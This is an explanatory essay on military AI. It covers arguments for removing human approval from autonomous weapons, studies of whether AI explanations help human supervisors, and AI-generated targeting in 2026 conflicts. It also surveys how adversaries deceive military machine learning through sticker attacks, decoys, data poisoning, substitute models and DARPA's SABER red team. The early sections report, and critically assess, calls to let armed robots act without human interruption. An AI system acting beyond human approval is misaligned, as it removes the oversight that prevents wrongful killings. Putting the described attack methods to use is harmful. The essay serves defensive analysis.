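In late 2020 Freedberg reported on experts who thought people were asking to understand and control too much. His Breaking Defense article *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* covers SESU (System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit), a program in which DARPA and the Army simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers reinforced by swarms of drones and ground robots. Once given a mission, the simulated swarms could organize themselves, recognize targets and attack them. Freedberg noted that AI could not yet do this in the real world and that Pentagon policy would not have allowed it. A SESU expert said that in the simulations "the humans constantly want to interrupt them".

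The most obvious drawback of human approval was delay. A robot that needs approval has to send a picture of the target, then wait for someone to look at it and press a button. The expert called this "an eternity at machine speed" and predicted that a force that slowed its AI to human speed would lose.

Approval also requires a network connection. A robot that can't reach its supervisor can't fire. The connection has to carry at least one clear picture, and often video, while the enemy jams signals and bombs transmitters. Moving the person from in the loop to on the loop would let the robot keep fighting when the connection failed, but nobody could stop it until the connection was restored.

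Freedberg thought the most insidious effect was on tactics, since an AI that people constantly direct will do only what people can think of. By playing thousands or millions of games, AI has found moves in chess, Go and StarCraft that surprised human opponents. A senior Army scientist said the simulated forces had discovered "some very tricky and interesting tactics". The Amidar player's last-moment turns also looked clever, but the researchers found otherwise when they changed the game. An army needs to know whether a surprising tactic works outside the simulation before relying on it.

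A private-sector scientist at the event complained of "an over-emphasis on explainability", which would be a "huge, huge limit on AI". Freedberg said this was a bit like asking a police dog to follow only scents a human can smell. The Army scientist said that people already rely on computations they don't understand, such as those that control fuel injection in a car engine. But an engine doesn't decide when to kill someone, as Freedberg pointed out, and its maker can test it in the conditions in which people will drive it.

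This is weak evidence for removing human approval. Reporters covering the conference could not name participants, so readers can't judge the speakers' expertise or interests. Freedberg did not report win–loss figures, how long approvals took, or whether the simulation included civilians or friendly troops whom the robots could mistake for enemies. If it did not include them, it could show how much approval reduces speed and performance but not how many mistakes approval prevents. Freedberg's article contains only the expert's prediction. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* reports that the slowed units lost to units with less human involvement, but it gives no figures either.

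Stuart Russell, who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, thought the research showed how easily limits could disappear. He said partial human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war". As a precedent, the strategist Peter Singer cited the United States, which opposed Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War but adopted the practice against Japan after Pearl Harbor.

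### Danzig's comparison to 1914

The SESU expert's argument is about a single fight, which the faster side tends to win. Danzig worried about what happens when both sides prepare to be fast. In his 2018 interview with Freedberg, he compared military AI to the railroads, telegraphs and mobilization plans of 1914, which let the great powers deploy huge armies quickly and so pressured leaders to strike first. The Kaiser was in the loop, but Germany's plans were so complex that when he asked whether he could fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him no.

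If two countries both remove human approval to gain speed, they may gain no advantage over each other, and both will have less time to find out whether an alarm is real. Freedberg saw a similar pressure in cyber weapons, which a country may have to use before the enemy fixes the flaw they exploit. But faster planning can also give leaders more choices. Freedberg thought AI might have helped the Kaiser by reworking the plan in time.

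By 2020, Freedberg's emphasis had shifted from making AI that people could trust to having people adapt to it, as his references to *Star Wars* show. In the film, Luke Skywalker switches off his targeting computer and destroys the Death Star by instinct. In 2017 Freedberg warned that this probably wouldn't work in real life, and concluded that engineers had to build AI that could earn people's trust. In 2020 he favored the computer again, but this time he wrote that if the experts were right, future warriors "may have to turn off their instincts and trust the computer". That condition is important because most of the 2020 article reports what others thought.

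### Do explanations improve decisions?

DARPA's explainable AI program began with the assumption behind Matheny's bargain, that the most accurate methods are the hardest to explain. In a retrospective, people who ran and evaluated the program report evidence that explainability can also improve performance (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*).

In his presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, for example, Matt Turek, a DARPA manager who led the program, describes a technique that compares the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence it learned from in training. The technique raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds. These gains are small, but they suggest that IARPA's 20–30% loss reflected the methods available at the time and was not inevitable.

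The program's user studies had about 12,700 participants. According to Turek, people preferred AI that explained its decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. He also reported explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs them.

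More recent experiments cast doubt on that last point. In a study led from the Army Research Laboratory, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from short profiles whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and three-quarters also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o. The explanations did not measurably change participants' accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation, but much of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

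In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI. Explanations raised their accuracy by leading them to accept more of the AI's correct advice, but they became no better at rejecting its mistakes. Following the AI more often generally helped because it was right 75% of the time, but it would be harmful if an enemy had found a way to make the AI wrong.

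In the same experiment, some participants saw separate assessments based on the car's photos and on its specifications. They followed the AI more when the two agreed, although the researchers had made sure that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. A targeting screen that shows two sensors agreeing might mislead a gunner in the same way.

The best evidence that explanations help comes from Druce and colleagues' later study, in which people played a version of StarCraft II with an AI helper. Players could choose when to use the helper, which performed better in some situations than others. After reviewing explanations of its past actions, they understood its strengths and weaknesses better and scored higher. The team was testing its own system, so others need to repeat the result. These players used explanations to learn when to rely on the AI, whereas participants in the other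 experiments had to judge one recommendation at a time. Explanations may therefore be most useful in training, where they don't slow anyone down in combat.

### Generative AI

A language model can now produce the plain-English explanation that took IARPA's researchers half their effort, but it is hard to know whether that explanation is true. Freedberg's publication, Breaking Defense, asked two retired generals who had led the Pentagon's AI center about this problem. *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT — but don't trust them yet* (2023) reports that ChatGPT wrongly described one of them, Jack Shanahan, as a fighter pilot and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind. When asked again, it made different errors, because it chose each word partly at random from the likely ones. Shanahan called such inventions "a showstopper for intelligence". Dimitry Fisher, an AI researcher in industry,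 said that these models "cannot show what their output has been inspired by". Even so, both generals wanted the Pentagon to start experimenting, and Shanahan's more immediate worry was that the government was doing too little.

Those models are now obsolete, and the military uses their successors on a large scale. Its generative AI website, GenAI.mil, had 1.1 million users two months after it opened, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*. But intelligence analysis is still hard to automate. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said in November that AI had "really earned its place" in target recognition but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell 2026, *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*). This fits Pfaff's distinction, because analysts can check a recognized target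 much more easily than a judgment about an enemy's intentions.

### Iran and Ukraine

In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

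At a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, 20 people at a time dividing the work around the clock could each spend nearly half an hour on a target. The SESU expert's argument about machine speed therefore doesn't apply to planned strikes, where a military can keep human approval if it assigns enough people. Demand for targets may still reduce that time. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that commanders work through their target lists after about two weeks and then start asking, "how fast can you generate targets?" The outlet found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI affected its users' judgment.

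The Pentagon has also left less time for the testing that Work wanted. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the deadline could be self-defeating because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has worked out where it fails, a problem Freedberg warned about in 2017.

Operators may also have to learn those failures again when the model changes. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to replace Anthropic's models in its classified work. By then more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

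Drones have already killed in Ukraine without human approval, according to a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy cited in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). In the reported test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed this and officially maintains that it fields no such systems.

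If the account is true, the drones avoided the delay and the dependence on a network that Freedberg described in 2020. But drones that fight without a link may leave no video or operator logs, so it would be hard to find out whether they had attacked the right people.

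## How enemies can deceive military machine learning

Ordinary tests measure how often a system fails by accident. Sikorsky's goal of one failure per billion flight hours, for example, makes sense only if failures come at random, but an enemy looks for them. If an image classifier gets one picture in a million wrong, testers will probably never see that picture, but an opponent who studies the classifier may find it and use it repeatedly. A commander therefore needs to know how hard it is to find and cause a system's failures, which a good test score doesn't show. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, argues that tests in normal conditions give no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is present.

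Freedberg took up this problem in *Big Bad Data* (Breaking Defense, November 2018). Deborah Frincke, research director of the National Security Agency (NSA), had warned an AI conference that "a smart adversary, who also has AI" was probably scrutinizing what the US did. Freedberg noted that military deception is old. Inflatable tanks helped persuade Hitler that the D-Day landings were a feint, and in 1999 Serbian troops added pans of warm water to their decoys to fool NATO's infrared sensors. Machine learning systems also make mistakes that no person would make, and an enemy can exploit them. An *adversarial attack* changes what such a system senses or learns from in order to make it err.

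### The stop-sign experiment

Freedberg's usual example of such deception was a stop sign. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, published by Breaking Defense in February 2019, he wrote that reflective tape had made the AI in self-driving cars mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The experiment was real but did not involve self-driving cars.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had used a computer to search for a pattern that would make a classifier give the sign a chosen wrong label from many distances and angles. They tested the stickers on two classifiers they had built, using photos taken from 15 fixed positions and video from a car moving at up to 20 mph.

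| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Attack success, fixed positions | Attack success, moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on US signs | 91% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Trained on German signs, with US stop signs added | 95.7% | 80% | 87.5% |

The attack was easier because the researchers had complete access to both classifiers and cropped each picture by hand around the sign. When they cropped less precisely, the success rate fell to about 70% and 60%. Freedberg later gave the sign as an example of a distortion that people wouldn't notice, but the stickers were easy to see, and the team had designed them to pass as graffiti.

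A car also has to find the sign in a whole scene, which is a detector's job. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran pictures and videos from Eykholt's team through two standard detectors. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method could fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports attacks that consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving conditions.

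In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide signs from four popular car models using published attacks, including the stop-sign method. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. One likely reason most failed is that once the cars' software detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed, so an attack must prevent detection every time the software checks for signs.

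Suppose the software takes 20 independent looks at a sign, and an attack hides the sign on 90% of them. The chance of hiding it every time is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. But an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. Even if a fake sign works on 10% of looks, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real looks are not independent, so the gap will usually be smaller, but the same logic suggests that a military system with this kind of memory would be easier to fool with decoys than with camouflage.

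Attackers can also exploit software that follows a target. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes umbrella patterns that draw camera-guided consumer drones toward the target they are following until they are close enough to catch in a net. But even the most transferable pattern worked only 18.2% of the time on models it wasn't designed for.

### Poisoned data

In *data poisoning*, an enemy corrupts the data a system trains on. Freedberg warned in 2018 that an enemy could feed an AI false data so that it learned "the version of reality they want it to know". His closest example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls had taught within hours to make racist remarks.

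A system that defends a computer network can learn the wrong thing even if nobody tampers with its data. It monitors the network to learn what normal activity looks like, then flags anything unusual. In Breaking Defense's *AI, Cybersecurity, & The Data Trap*, Dean Souleles, chief technology adviser to the Director of National Intelligence, asked how he could know what was normal. "We simply don't know," he said. Freedberg pointed out that if intruders are already inside while the system is learning, it may learn to treat their activity as normal.

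Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI center, thought this was much harder than recognizing objects in video. Analysts can label a truck in a picture, but as Freedberg wrote, people have no intuitive sense of what a computer virus looks like. Lynne Parker, a White House AI official, added that data could look perfectly good even after someone had tampered with it.

Freedberg gave no example of an enemy poisoning a military system. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a current research program, lists poisoning among the attacks that researchers have not yet demonstrated in operational settings.

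### Finding a model's weaknesses

"If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system," Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, told Freedberg in 2018. Someone who has the training data can see what it leaves out, or train a similar model and look for mistakes that the original is likely to share. Freedberg pointed out that an enemy may already have the data, because good data is so hard to get that many datasets are widely shared.

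Keeping the data secret may not help much. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study for the RAND Corporation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues attacked a simple image classifier that was normally right 73% of the time. With complete knowledge of the model, they reduced its accuracy to 8%. Without its data or design, they developed the attack on a substitute model and still reduced accuracy to 18%. But they could alter every pixel digitally, and the substitute's training data closely resembled the original's. The failed attacks in Wang and colleagues' road tests suggest that such methods transfer much less easily to real equipment.

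An enemy can also study a model's inputs and outputs, which Freedberg wrote in 2019 could reveal the algorithm between them. He described manifolds as "arcane mathematical formulae" that machine learning uses to extract patterns. A manifold is a space, not a formula, and it looks flat at close range, as the Earth's surface does. Manifolds are useful for describing realistic data, which occupies very little of the space of possible data. For example, a color picture 32 pixels square consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. Many researchers think the combinations that look like real pictures lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, and that a neural network learns something about its shape. Building a second model that gives similar answers may be enough for an enemy to find the first model's mistakes, even without recovering a formula.

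Freedberg also presented generative adversarial networks as part of a battle of AI against AI. He correctly described the basic mechanism, in which one network generates fake data, another tries to tell it from real data, and each improves in response to the other. But the same team normally trains both networks together to produce realistic data. The word "adversarial" refers to the networks' contest with each other, not to an attack on an enemy's system. His comparison to Darwinian evolution is also misleading, because training repeatedly adjusts the same two networks and does not breed new ones from the winners. The stop-sign researchers, by contrast, searched for a pattern that would fool a classifier that did not change.

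### Enemy AI as a target

Most of the 2019 article was about deceiving the other side. At a special operations conference, Mike Kramer, who headed technology and strategy at the Pentagon's Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Organization, dismissed fears of Terminator-like enemy robots. "This is an attack surface," he said. Freedberg's example was Russia's Uran-9, a robotic mini-tank. He suggested attacking its algorithms with hacking, jamming and deception instead of waiting to shoot at it.

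Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University used a model called the AI stack to explain where such a system might be vulnerable. *The AI stack* (Moore, Hebert and Shaneman, 2018) had presented the model as a blueprint for building AI, but Shaneman told the conference that the same diagram also showed how to tear a system down. As Freedberg described it, planning software needs models of how the world works, and machine learning, which builds those models, needs accurate data and a lot of computing power.

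A fault can spread upward because each layer relies on the output of the layer below. If a classifier labels a decoy as a tank, a false tank appears in the military's picture of the battlefield, and planning software that is working correctly may send forces to meet it. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a similar problem without any enemy involved. As Zhang and colleagues recount, its software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact, and each change erased the record of her movement. The software that predicted paths then had too little history to work out that she was crossing.

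Freedberg overstated the stack's fragility when he compared it to a house of cards that collapses if anyone disturbs a single layer. Higher layers can absorb a fault. The cars in Wang and colleagues' study did this by keeping signs in memory.

Nick Wager of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency called autonomy an Achilles' heel for both sides. He expected rivals to gain an early advantage by accepting more risk, then to struggle because they gave junior leaders less freedom to make decisions. He also thought a machine was easier to defeat than a person. Freedberg reported no test of an enemy system to support either prediction.

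### How hard is it to hide?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. When they added patterns digitally, detection fell almost to zero. They then attached printed patterns to a real Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patterns confused the software at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera couldn't make them out clearly, even though the team had complete knowledge of the software. At the distances from which military aircraft might watch, an enemy would plausibly need patterns at least the size of a football field.

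This is bad news for Kramer too, since American forces would find it just as hard to hide from an enemy's AI. But recognition software can still be easy to fool. In the team's test of software that identifies speakers, a sophisticated adversarial attack reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%, while slightly lower recording quality reduced it to 32%, so an enemy has no reason to prefer the sophisticated attack.

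The study also left out decoys and digital tampering. Decoys may be the more serious omission, because creating a false detection can be much easier than preventing a true one. The researchers noted that false alarms could overwhelm the people checking them until they had to ignore the AI. An enemy could then cause the outcome Freedberg feared in 2017, in which soldiers give up on a system they no longer trust.

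### Defenses and where they fail

Freedberg wrote that comparing visual, radar and infrared sensors can catch deceptions that would fool any one of them. ATLAS was meant to compare its own sensors in this way. If an enemy has a 10% chance of fooling each of three sensors independently, the chance of fooling at least two is 2.8%. But one decoy may fool several sensors, as the Serbians' warm water did. Zhang and colleagues warn against a simple majority vote because two of the three sensor systems on the Uber car failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. They recommend software that tracks each object over time and combines the evidence about it.

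Frincke wanted AI developers to work with specialists, such as experts in camouflaged equipment, who could check whether a system was learning the right thing. Their checks help catch mislabeled data, but they don't protect a well-trained model from altered inputs. The classifiers in the stop-sign experiment recognized ordinary signs well but misread signs with stickers on them.

The NSA also let its analysts mark the computer's findings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Frincke said made the system "very strong" over time. But this feedback is weakest against hiding, because analysts can't mark an object that never appears on their screens. If a decoy fools the analyst too, a thumbs-up trains the system to repeat the mistake.

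Shaneman proposed "algorithmic agility", which means constantly adjusting a model so that an enemy can't learn its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea, splitting the training data among three models so that a replacement would be ready if an enemy stole one. Each model was weaker because it learned from less data. Under attack, the three were right only 10–12% of the time, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

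Changing a model works better once the defender knows what the attack looks like. In simulations, the team used small reflectors to disrupt software that finds vehicles in radar images, and the software's score fell from 57 to 32. Retraining it with the reflectors present brought the score back to 56. Retraining is fairly quick, but noticing the attack may take much longer, especially if its purpose is to keep something hidden.

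### SABER and the tests still to come

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to find out how well these attacks work outside the laboratory. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced SABER, its 24-month program to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, for AI-enabled military systems. The program's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy might instead attack the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links. Bastian planned nine months of exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles, then similar exercises with drones.

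Much of this work is recent. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet.

SABER will also exclude large language models, the kind of AI that the Pentagon used to generate targets in Iran. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the exercises to "discriminative AI", such as software that classifies images. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes separate tests for frontier AI companies. To corrupt one of their models, an attacker would typically first gain access through a network intrusion, stolen credentials or an insider, then sabotage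 the model's development. Under the proposal, the government would pay expert teams to attempt both steps, using replicas of the companies' training systems for the sabotage.
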